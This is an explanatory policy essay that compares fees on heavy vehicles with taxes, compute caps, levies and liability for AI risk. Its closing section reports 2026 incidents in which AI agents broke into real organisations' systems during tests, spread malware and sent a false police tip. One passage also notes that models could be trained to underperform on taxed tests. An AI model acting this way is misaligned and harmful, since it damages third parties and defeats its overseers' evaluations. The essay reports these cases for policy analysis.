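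The city's excise tax, which people pay when they title a vehicle, also depends on weight, but each step up in weight class adds only 1 percent of the vehicle's value to the tax, or $500 on a $50,000 vehicle. Fuel economy affects the tax far more. For a petrol car in the lightest class, the rate is 9 percent if the car gets 20 miles per gallon or less in city driving and 1.5 percent if it gets at least 40.

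Paris charges visitors more to park heavy cars on the street. In a February 2024 referendum, 54.5 percent of voters supported the special rate, on a turnout of just under 6 percent. Since October 2024, visitors have paid triple for combustion cars of at least 1.6 tonnes and for electric cars and plug-in hybrids of at least 2 tonnes, according to *Curbing the SUV boom in Paris*, which Sermondadaz (2024) wrote for the city government. Parking meters and apps get the weights from the national vehicle register. The World Economic Forum's *Paris just voted to triple parking fees for SUVs* puts the price of six hours in the centre at €225 for a heavy car and €75 for others.

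The €150 difference for one afternoon is more than half of what Anderson and Auffhammer would charge for 1,000 pounds in a year. Yet a resident who drives a heavy SUV in the city every day pays no surcharge, according to Ville de Paris' *Triplement du tarif de stationnement pour les SUV* (2024). Carsifu's *Paris parking fees massively hiked for SUV drivers* (2024) reports that tradespeople and disabled drivers are also exempt. Sermondadaz calculates that 9.4 percent of combustion cars with residents' permits are over the limit, but their owners don't have to pay the surcharge.

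Ait Kadi (2026) reports in *Se garer à Paris va coûter encore plus cher* that Paris will raise the ordinary rate for visitors by €2 an hour in April 2027, to €8 in the centre, and cut the maximum stay from six hours to four. Some electric cars still park free, but they would pay a quarter of the normal rate from July 2027 if the council agrees in December, according to Guyot (2026) in *Paris veut mettre fin au stationnement gratuit des voitures électriques*.

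The table compares the charges for a petrol car and an electric car that each weigh 1,950 kg (about 4,300 pounds). It excludes emissions charges and Washington's excise tax.

| Charge | Petrol car | Electric car |
|---|---|---|
| France, once | €6,775 | Nothing |
| Norway, once | About 213,000 kroner | About 18,000 kroner |
| Washington DC, each year | $175 | $40 for the first two years if new, then $70 |
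| Central Paris, six-hour visit | €225 | €75 at most |

No published study seems to isolate the effect of any of these fees on what people buy or how many people die. In the July 2026 reply, the French ministry said the government had asked the car industry to keep studying how the taxes affect sales. Sermondadaz presented the Paris scheme eight weeks after it began, which was too early to judge it.

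The French tax would be hard to evaluate because the government also made its tax on carbon dioxide emissions stricter and subsidized electric cars at the same time. The electric share of new registrations rose by three percentage points to 20 percent in 2025. Someone who replaces a 1,600 kg petrol car with a 2,000 kg electric one avoids the tax but makes the fleet heavier. A useful test would be to compare sales of petrol models just above and just below 1,500 kg, before and after January 2026, when the threshold fell to that weight from 1,600 kg.

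### Rules that reward size

Other rules can push buyers and manufacturers the opposite way. US fuel-economy standards set a minimum average for each manufacturer's vehicles, which makes inefficient vehicles more expensive to sell and efficient ones cheaper. Anderson and Auffhammer cite an estimate that the standards made pickups about $200 more expensive relative to the smallest cars, while their own fuel tax would add more than $4,000 over a pickup's life.

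When Anderson and Auffhammer wrote in 2011, light trucks also had to meet a much lower standard than cars. A manufacturer could therefore comply more easily by selling a family an SUV, which counted as a truck, instead of a large car. In their crash data, the design of light trucks increases the danger to others but gives the people inside little or no extra protection, so the rules encouraged vehicles they should have discouraged. Li attributes the weaker rules largely to lobbying by manufacturers and estimates that the three big American carmakers gained the most from the arms race.

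Raising the standards without fixing this problem can increase traffic deaths. Anderson and Auffhammer cite Jacobsen's estimate that raising them by one mile per gallon could cause 149 more deaths a year if cars and trucks kept separate standards. Jacobsen found no increase if both had to meet the same standard, or if each vehicle's target depended on its footprint, the area between its wheels.

The United States has since adopted footprint-based targets. They give manufacturers no reason to add weight to a vehicle of a given size, but a longer or wider vehicle gets an easier target. The standards have had little force since 2025, when Congress cut the fine for missing them to zero.

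Japan set fuel-economy targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Suppose the target is 16 km per litre just below a weight threshold and 13 km per litre just above it. A manufacturer whose car is just below the threshold and gets 14 km per litre can comply by adding a few kilograms, which may be cheaper than improving the engine.

In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Ito and Sallee looked for this behaviour. They found clusters of models just above the weight thresholds, whereas weights should be spread fairly smoothly without such an incentive. When Japan moved the thresholds, the clusters moved too. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clusters, because shifts in what buyers wanted would be very unlikely to match the changes in the thresholds. Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule made about a tenth of vehicles heavier, by 110 kg on average.

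Fee thresholds also give manufacturers a reason to adjust a car's weight, but downward. The incentive is still uneven. In Washington DC, one extra pound at 6,000 pounds costs an owner $250 a year, while going from 3,500 to 4,999 pounds adds nothing to the fee. The French scale avoids this because every kilogram above 1,499 raises the fee.

### Families, rural drivers and pedestrians

Large families need more seats, so a fee on weight can look like a penalty for having children. In the French National Assembly, the sponsors of one amendment objected that a threshold of 1.5 tonnes would hit middle-class families who buy models such as the Peugeot 3008 and the Dacia Sandero. The Sandero weighs well under 1.5 tonnes. The ministry's figures also suggest the effect is narrower, since only 19 percent of new cars were heavy enough to fall under the tax in the first four months of 2026.

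France lets families with at least three children deduct 200 kg per child from a car's taxable weight, according to Laura (2026), writing for the parking app Seety. This protects them from the tax but removes most of their reason to choose a lighter car. For a family with three children, the deduction is worth about €8,000 on a 2,000 kg petrol car and nothing on a 1,400 kg one. Paying every large family the same amount in cash would help them as much without rewarding them for choosing a heavier car.

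The same reasoning applies to electric cars. The sponsors of another amendment in the Assemblée nationale wanted to exempt electric cars from the weight tax, which they said would cost buyers €3,200 on average and up to €21,000. Others there proposed a separate scale that would start at 1,600 kg after deducting 300 kg for the battery, so that buyers of small and compact electric cars would pay nothing. The second proposal is better because it lets the government reward people for going electric and still charge more for a heavy electric SUV than for a light electric hatchback.

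People in the countryside often drive long distances and may need a heavy vehicle for towing or rough roads. A charge per mile would cost them more than a yearly fee would. It is unclear whether they should pay less than other drivers. They may meet fewer vehicles, which would reduce the harm below $233 a year, but crashes at higher speeds are more likely to kill. Governments could also exempt working vehicles, but the exemptions would need careful limits. The French tax covers pickups with five or more seats but exempts those used only for ski lifts and ski areas.

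Anderson and Auffhammer point out that the government could also return the money to vehicle owners. If each owner received an equal share, the owner of an average vehicle would pay $411 a year and get $411 back. Someone whose vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier than average would lose $233 overall, and someone whose vehicle was 1,000 pounds lighter would gain $233. Owners would have just as much reason to choose a lighter vehicle, and a poorer household with a small car would receive more than it paid.

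A fee on weight is harder to defend as a way to protect pedestrians. Sermondadaz cites a finding that the risk of killing a pedestrian in a collision rises by 12 percent for every extra 500 kg, but attributes this to the height of the bumper and bonnet. In Tyndall's data, height also appears to matter more than weight. The fee therefore charges the owner of a heavy, low electric saloon for a danger to pedestrians that the car mostly doesn't add, and misses the danger from a light crossover with a tall front. It helps pedestrians only to the extent that people who give up heavy vehicles choose lower ones.

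A government could also charge for front-end height. Height is as easy to measure as weight, and a manufacturer can lower a bonnet without making the vehicle smaller inside, so this fee might change designs more than purchases. The weight fee would then need to cover only the harm to people in other vehicles, for which the evidence is much stronger.

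## Taxes on AI computing power and capability

A weight fee is practical because anyone can check a car's weight on a scale, and crash records show how much harm an extra 1,000 pounds does to other people. A tax on dangerous AI would also need to be based on a quantity that is easy to check and closely tied to harm. The main candidates are the compute (computing power) that developers use to train a system, the compute they use to run it, its capability in tests, and the revenue it earns.

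### What could take the place of pounds

Gan separates two sources of danger. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. "State hazard" comes from using a model of a given capability, and it builds up month by month. A tax on training compute targets step hazard, and a tax on running the model targets state hazard. Gan assumes that each accounts for half of the danger when AI companies develop at full speed. If that is roughly right, taxing only one would leave much of the danger untaxed.

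Running models also takes a lot of compute. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that an average query to a large language model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations and that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. That comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year. By comparison, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

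A government could tax this use by the token, the small piece of text that models read and write. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge at the point of sale in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks* (2026). AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, so the records exist. But Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a token tax would not cover the training of models, and that firms could avoid it by running their own systems. It also would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026, because nobody was buying their output.

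Capability seems closer than computing power to what people fear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one estimate of each model's capability, which could in principle serve as a tax base. However, a developer could train a model to do badly on the taxed tests, whereas a carmaker can't make a car weigh less on the scale than it does on the road. Two models with the same score can also differ greatly in how well their safeguards work.

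Revenue is easy to audit but only loosely related to danger, and a system that a company keeps for its own research earns no revenue. Profit is an even worse tax base. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

| Tax base | Danger it could track | How to pay less without reducing the danger |
|---|---|---|
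| Training compute | Building a more capable system | Use better algorithms, copy another model or train abroad |
| Compute for running models | Misuse and accidents in everyday use | Train longer so that the model is cheaper to run |
| Measured capability | What the system is able to do | Make the system do badly on tests |
| Revenue | How widely customers use the system | Keep the best system for internal use |

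### Less compute for the same danger

Compute is the closest equivalent to vehicle weight, since developers need expensive chips that are fairly easy to count. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, whereas 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight does about as much damage this year as last year.

Estimates of this trend vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models, that it halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times.

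Suppose a tax covers only training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a system that takes exactly that many to train is dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, developers can build an equally dangerous system with a tenth of the compute in about two years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, they can do so in about seven months. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and *The Closing Window* warns that small, unmonitored clusters of chips could eventually be enough to train such a system.

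*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to take longer for small developers. It attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. A developer with little compute would have gained less from them than the average estimates imply. This evidence is partly extrapolated, and it doesn't cover improvements made to a model after its main training run.

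Companies can also get around a compute tax through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company that distils a heavily taxed model pays tax on its own, smaller training run and perhaps on the tokens it buys, but its model gains some of the same abilities. If the danger comes from those abilities, the company pays too little tax on its model.

Developers also use distillation to reduce the compute their own models need to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that they can cut this compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much for training. Taxing only the compute used to run models would encourage this, while a tax only on training would discourage it. Taxing every operation at the same rate would remove the tax incentive to shift compute between the two.

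Compute still helps identify the leading companies in any given year. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the companies at the capability frontier are likely to remain among the biggest users. A compute tax could therefore fall on the leading companies but still be too high or too low.

### A fee for a one-in-10,000 risk

Suppose that a system adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost other people $10 trillion. The expected harm, and therefore the corrective tax, is

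0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion a year.

The fee should be $10 billion if the true probability is ten times higher, and $100 million if it is ten times lower. An error in the size of the loss has the same effect. AI has no equivalent of crash records from which to calculate the 0.01.

To collect the fee through compute, the government would also have to convert it into a rate per operation. If the system took 10²⁶ operations to train, the first year's fee is $10 for every 10¹⁸ operations. At half the top speed that Bornstein and Bedi give for Nvidia's H100 chip, that is about $2.40 for each hour a chip runs. The purchase price of a $30,000 chip, spread over four years of constant use, is about 86 cents an hour.

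This rate would soon be out of date. If another developer could build an equally dangerous system a year later with a third of the compute, it would owe $333 million. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold instead, the developer would owe $17 million. A developer that increased its training compute fivefold would owe $5 billion, whether or not its new system was five times as dangerous.

### When a cap works better than a fee

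A government could limit how much compute developers use instead of charging a fee for it. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* in 1974. A fee and a cap can produce the same result if the government knows exactly how much developers gain from compute. Otherwise, the better choice depends on how quickly harm grows as they use more of it.

Suppose the government expects the next unit of compute to be worth 12 to developers, minus the number of units already in use. A fee of 8 per unit would then lead them to use 4 units, the same as a cap of 4. But each unit turns out to be worth 3 more than expected. The table shows the results if every unit does a harm of 8, and if the harm from the next unit is twice the number in use. Losses are relative to the outcome with the best amount of compute.

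| Harm from the next unit | Best amount | With a fee of 8 | With a cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 7 units | 7 units, no loss | 4 units, loss of 4.5 |
| Twice the number in use | 5 units | 7 units, loss of 6 | 4 units, loss of 1.5 |

In general, a cap on compute is better than a fee when the harm from an additional unit rises faster than its value to developers falls. If harm rises steeply, a fee that is slightly too low allows a lot of extra damage. A fee is better when harm per unit is constant, because a fee equal to that harm leads developers to use more compute only if it is worth more to them than the harm it causes.

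Uncertainty about the probability of disaster does not by itself favor a cap over a fee. If the government misjudges the harm by a factor of ten but is right about developers' gains, the fee and the cap both lead to 4 units, so they are equally wrong. A cap works better if danger rises sharply beyond some level of capability, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model with a safety threshold. A cap also works better if a discovery makes compute both more profitable and more dangerous, because under a fee developers would respond by using more of it.

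These conditions are plausible for loss of control over AI, but less plausible for harms that grow gradually with use, such as fraud. A fee suits vehicle weight well because one more heavy car adds about the same danger whether there are a million others or slightly more.

A fixed cap on compute also restricts capability less as algorithms improve. Dividing the allowance among companies is another difficulty. Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI, mainly to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They describe two ways existing pollution schemes hand out free allowances. One gives each company a shrinking fraction of its past emissions. The other, more common method gives allowances in proportion to current output, which rewards efficiency but lets the total grow with output. A scheme to limit AI danger would need a fixed total, and allowances based on past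 use would favour the companies already ahead.

### Whether more expensive compute makes AI safer

A tax on compute could make an AI system more dangerous if the developer responds by spending less on safety, whereas a tax on heavy cars can't make an individual car more dangerous. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer is more likely to win a prize if it performs better relative to its rivals, but nobody gets a prize if there is a disaster.

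If a developer uses *X*ₚ units of compute for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, its performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^*β* and its odds of not causing a disaster are

*s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*).

*A* and *B* measure how productive the compute is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve as compute increases. *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If the developer multiplies both amounts of compute by *c*, the odds are multiplied by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

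For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance. If a tax leads the developer to halve both uses of compute, the odds improve to 5.7 to 1 (85 percent) when *θ* is 2, but worsen to 3.4 to 1 (77 percent) when *θ* is 0.5.

There is little evidence on which case is realistic. Jensen and colleagues mention a study in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew, but the study does not measure *θ* for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that limiting resources can backfire, in their case when there are few companies.

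The objection is serious, but it leaves out the value of delay. Delay does nothing for safety in the model of Jensen and colleagues, but in Gan's model safety knowledge accumulates every month, so a tax that slowed developers down could reduce risk even if they spent less on safety. The delay might be short, though. Gan calculates that halving the share of compute used for capability research would lengthen the most dangerous period only from 18 to 22 months, because total compute keeps doubling every six months and research speeds up only with the square root of compute.

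If a government taxed compute for performance but exempted compute for safety, companies could label ordinary research as safety work to avoid the tax, since the same chips serve both purposes. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a level of safety. Such contracts would avoid the labelling problem only if somebody could measure the resulting safety.

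They also examine subsidies for a single developer. A very large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small one may do harm by speeding up the favoured developer without ending the race. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, subsidizing the more productive developer tends to be better than subsidizing its weaker rival, though giving no subsidy can be better than either.

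When one developer considers a disaster worse than the other does, subsidizing the more cautious developer can also lead the less cautious one to cut corners to keep up. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidizing the less cautious developer was safer. They found these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by proving them. The result about very large subsidies depends on the prize having a fixed value, because a developer that wanted the benefits of AI sooner would keep hurrying even without rivals.

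Later work examines the same trade-off but does not settle how developers would respond to a tax. Gan and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) both cite the paper, but Gan's model sets the shares of compute directly and does not show how a price would change them.

### Developers that the tax can't reach

An AI company that moves its training abroad to avoid a tax can still cause a disaster at home, whereas a driver who moves abroad to avoid a weight fee takes the danger from their car with them. Suppose a tax cuts training in one country by 100 units, 50 of which move to a country where each unit is twice as dangerous. The total danger is then unchanged, and the first country has lost some of its AI industry.

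Faivre and Cen warn that companies may shift data centres, training or reported profits to wherever taxes are lowest. Irwin and colleagues' token tax is harder to avoid this way because it applies where customers use AI, not where the computers are. A foreign company selling to American customers would pay the same as an American one. The tax would not cover a foreign company's sales elsewhere or a model it used only for its own research.

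Even if a tax doesn't push any AI development elsewhere, rivals that don't pay it can carry on. Gan finds that when a single lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way to that pace, so risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. This is still better than rivals speeding up, which is a common fear, but how they respond depends on how the labs share the prize.

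A national tax is therefore most useful when most leading developers operate or sell in the country that imposes it. Spending the revenue on safety research that foreign developers could use would also help.

### Benefits to people outside the company

Unlike a heavy car, an AI system might benefit strangers. If a company's model helps scientists find a treatment, patients may gain far more than the company earns. A corrective tax should equal the harm to others minus the benefits to others that the company cannot charge for. In the illustrative case, if the system did $1 billion of expected harm and brought outsiders $600 million of such benefits, the tax should be $400 million. If the benefits were worth $3 billion, the company should receive a $2 billion subsidy.

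The benefits that count against a tax are the ones it would eliminate. If a tax only delays a technology, those are mostly the benefits during the delay. Suppose a one-year delay costs outsiders $500 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth $1 trillion, but not if it lowers the chance by only one point, which is worth $100 billion. People who agree about the benefits of AI can therefore disagree about whether to tax or subsidize it because they disagree about the danger.

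Combining everything into one rate would also discard information. A government could instead pay for medical discoveries and tax dangerous training. A company with a useful but dangerous system would then still have a reason to make it safer.

Some economists oppose any tax on compute. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, writes that it is "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that supporters overlook its economic effects. Economists generally prefer to tax what people consume rather than the equipment businesses use to produce it. Brookings' *Future tax policy* applies this distinction to AI, separating final services from productive investment.

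This is a good argument against using a compute tax to raise general revenue. It is weaker against a corrective tax, which is meant to discourage activity that harms others. The two purposes conflict, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use brings in little money, and a tax high in revenue probably does little to slow AI down.

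### Charging AI companies for help with cooperation

No government can tax every AI developer in the world, so *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a charge that developers would pay voluntarily. The proposal builds on Tan's model, in which players enter a "suicide region" where they launch AGI even though they expect to lose.

An independent body, the matchmaker, finds two companies that could gain by sharing compute, data or research findings. It arranges the deal, which makes both companies more valuable but also brings the launch of AGI closer. The matchmaker charges them a fee equal to the expected harm the deal adds, and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. This research makes safety knowledge grow faster, so a launch becomes less risky and the suicide region eventually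 disappears.

Companies join if the fee is lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging one without help. They might deal directly after the first introduction, but the matchmaker could exclude them from later deals. Kapelko argues that this threat is strong because there are few leading companies and each expects to want many more deals.

To calculate the fee, Kapelko assumes that the probability of a safe launch after *τ* years of safety research is 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the speed of learning. If a deal raises the companies' combined value by a fraction *g*, and their value normally grows at a rate *μ*, the launch comes about 2*g*/*μ* years sooner. For a disaster that costs *D*, the fee is

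*λ*e^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2*g*/*μ*.

Suppose *λ* and *μ* are both 0.2 a year, launch is five years away, and a deal adds 2 percent to the value of two companies worth $1 trillion each. The launch then comes about 0.2 years sooner, and the chance that it is safe falls by about 1.5 percentage points. If a disaster costs $10 trillion, the fee is about $147 billion, but the deal is worth only $40 billion to the companies, so they decline.

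Refusing such a deal is the right result, but it leaves the matchmaker with no money for research. A bigger deal wouldn't help, because the gain and the fee both grow in proportion to *g*. With these numbers, companies make deals only if their average value is more than 37 percent of the cost of a disaster. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to comfortably exceed any reasonable fee, but that is least likely when the possible disaster is very large, which is when the research matters most.

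The matchmaker also charges only for the acceleration its own deals cause. A company that races alone pays nothing, so the mechanism reduces risk only through the research it funds. Some of that research could make AI more capable as well as safer. Kapelko shows that if too large a share of it increases capability, no amount of additional money would let safety catch up before companies launch. Under a stricter version of the calculation, even a small share makes very large spending counterproductive. The matchmaker would need to screen projects carefully, but Kapelko admits that researchers have no accepted way to separate the two effects for some important kinds of work.

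National AI programmes could also ignore the matchmaker. Kapelko replies that the United States and China already avoid cooperating, so little would be lost. But the two countries would continue to race without paying a fee for it.

### Taxes that pay for oversight

Faivre and Cen accept that governments often can't estimate the harm well enough to price it, and they describe the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative. But they argue that a tax can be useful if it pays for people to investigate the danger. The rate then depends on the cost of inspectors, tests and auditors, which a government can estimate much better than the chance of a catastrophe.

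The levy could be small. The 2026 US budget provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that studies advanced AI. That is 1 percent of the illustrative $1 billion fee. Faivre and Cen compare such a levy to the fees tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. Tax authorities already know how to collect money and audit companies. Congress can also pass tax measures with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills can need a larger majority in the Senate.

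To address the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, because thresholds based on compute or model size are "brittle" and companies can restructure to stay below them. Such a tax would do little to discourage any particular risk. At present it would also miss unprofitable developers, including the leading ones Ramzanali lists.

A levy that funds oversight leaves the incentive to race in place, and it reduces danger only if the regulator finds problems and has the power to act on them. Lawmakers would also have to reserve the money for oversight, since tax revenue can otherwise be spent on anything. A regulator funded by a compute tax might become reluctant to slow the industry, because doing so would shrink its own budget. Fixing the regulator's budget and charging each company a share of it avoids this problem.

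New York has enacted a levy of this kind. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* requires large frontier developers to pay proportional assessments to fund a new state oversight office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* reports that Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill in Congress to charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. An H100 chip and its cooling use roughly a kilowatt, so the charge would add about a cent per hour of use, compared with $2.40 for the illustrative catastrophic-risk fee. An electricity tax of this size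 might help pay for power lines, but it would hardly affect how fast companies develop AI.

Senator Ron Wyden has also proposed an excise tax on data centres and would exclude them from some tax breaks, according to *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026). In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes Representative Greg Casar's plan to tax AI tokens and spend the proceeds on jobs in construction, child care and elder care as automation spreads. In an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar explains that the bill measures both tokens and revenue so that companies can't escape the tax by changing how they define a token.

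Senator Mark Kelly's bill shows how hard it is to define a tax base for computing. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes the bill as a way to use technology profits to address job losses. The tax commentator Leahey (2026) notes that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. Kilobytes measure the amount of data, not the number of calculations a computer performs on it, so the tax could be the same for two tasks that require very different amounts of computing.

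Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and give the federal government a 50 percent share in leading AI companies, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Bramwell, 2026). That would give the public half of the profits. But because the other shareholders' gains and losses would both be halved, the companies would choose between speed and safety much as they do now, unless the government used its votes to change that.

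These bills mainly address jobs, public revenue and the costs of data centres. As of December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a tax on training compute or measured capability. New York may limit compute instead of taxing it. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the state's law would require independent audits and could restrict the computing resources that AI companies use.

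## Liability and insurance

To set a corrective tax on AI, a government has to estimate the chance of a disaster before one happens. Under liability, a court measures the harm afterwards and makes the company that caused it pay. The company still has to estimate the risk in advance, but it usually knows more about its own systems than the government does. If it expects to pay for all the harm, it has as much reason to be careful as if it were going to suffer the harm itself.

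In the two-driver example, the race would end if a court made each driver pay the other's crash costs. A driver with a light car would pay 4 if the other car was light and 3 if it was heavy. A driver with a heavy car would pay 7 if the other car was light and 5 if it was heavy. The light car would be the better choice in both cases, so both drivers would buy one.

If drivers were liable for every death in the vehicles they hit, they would pay mostly through their insurance premiums. An extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight would add about $233 a year to the expected cost of insuring a driver, the same as Anderson and Auffhammer's fee.

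### Why owners of heavy vehicles rarely pay

American courts generally hold drivers liable only if they were negligent, meaning that they drove less carefully than the law requires. White points out that courts apply the same standard to a pickup as to a small car. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit usually pays nothing if their pickup kills someone, even if the victim would have survived being hit by a small car. The threat of a lawsuit, like that of a traffic fine, therefore encourages people to drive carefully but not to choose a lighter vehicle.

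White suggests a stricter standard for heavy vehicles, such as driving 10 miles per hour below the speed limit. This would make heavy vehicles less convenient and their crashes less deadly, but a driver who complied would still pay nothing for the remaining harm.

In 1995, fifteen states used some form of no-fault system, in which people bear their own losses or claim on their own insurance, whoever caused the crash. Under such a system, when a pickup hits a small car, most of the cost stays with the people in the car, which gives them another reason to buy a pickup.

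Many drivers are also judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for the harm they cause, so the threat of being sued deters them too little. Anderson and Auffhammer compare the $5.8 million value of a statistical life with the wealth of American families, only 7 percent of which had a net worth above $1 million in 2001. Compulsory insurance could pay what drivers cannot, but 44 states required $25,000 or less of coverage per injured person, and Florida and New Hampshire required none.

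Low limits also reduce what insurers have to gain by charging more for weight. Even if drivers were liable for every death, an insurer that paid at most $25,000 for each one would expect an extra 1,000 pounds to cost it

0.0011 × 0.0365 × $25,000 ≈ $1 a year.

Even with a limit of $300,000, the cost would be only about $12. Unsurprisingly, then, State Farm charged the same for liability cover whatever the vehicle, according to a 2002 article White cites. GE Auto Insurance even charged pickup and SUV owners in Missouri less than car owners, although some other insurers charged them more.

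Uninsured drivers make light cars more expensive to insure. In some states up to 30 percent of drivers had no insurance, so people who buy liability cover usually also buy cover for their own injuries if an uninsured driver hits them. This extra cover costs more for a light car because its occupants are more likely to be hurt.

Liability works better for injuries than for deaths. Anderson and Auffhammer cite an estimate of $214,000 for an incapacitating injury, which many drivers' policies could cover. A state could charge owners for the deaths that vehicle weight causes only if it held careful drivers liable and required millions of dollars of coverage. White's proposals to raise minimum coverage and replace no-fault systems would help, but careful drivers would still not be liable.

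### Break-ins during AI tests

Damages deter an AI company only if its victims can find out who harmed them, win in court and collect the money. Incidents in 2026 suggest that even finding out who caused the harm can be difficult.

Nine days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models reached production data in one case and compromised a company's network in another. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model also uploaded malware to a public site, and that the malware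 ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations noticed the break-ins at the time. Anthropic found them only when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. By contrast, people hit by a pickup almost always know it. If victims discover only one AI incident in ten, a company that pays full damages for each one discovered still pays for only a tenth of the harm.

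Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. In a different kind of incident, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's October report, the tip was marked as spam, and the police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

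The affected organisations presumably bore the cost of investigating and repairing their own systems, and the police had to deal with a worthless tip. It is not publicly clear whether any of the AI companies has compensated them. Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue OpenAI and instead asked it for $100 million in compute and complete records of what its models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

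These incidents do not show that competition makes AI companies careless. Anthropic described its own incidents as a failure to contain the tests, and a company without rivals could make the same mistake. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein, cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The later cases at Meta and Google make a pattern more likely, but they don't show its cause. Records of a company skipping safety checks to release a model before a rival would be better evidence that competition plays a part.

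### Harm to users and harm to strangers

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to its users. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

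A chatbot's users are like the people inside a heavy car, while Hugging Face is more like the driver of the other car. The difference matters because a company that harms its users can lose customers even if nobody sues. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this market pressure adds to the effect of liability when a product harms its buyers, but is too weak to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm other people. The distinction isn't perfect, because a child may be unable to judge whether a chatbot is safe, and a chatbot can also harm people who don't use it by helping a user attack them.

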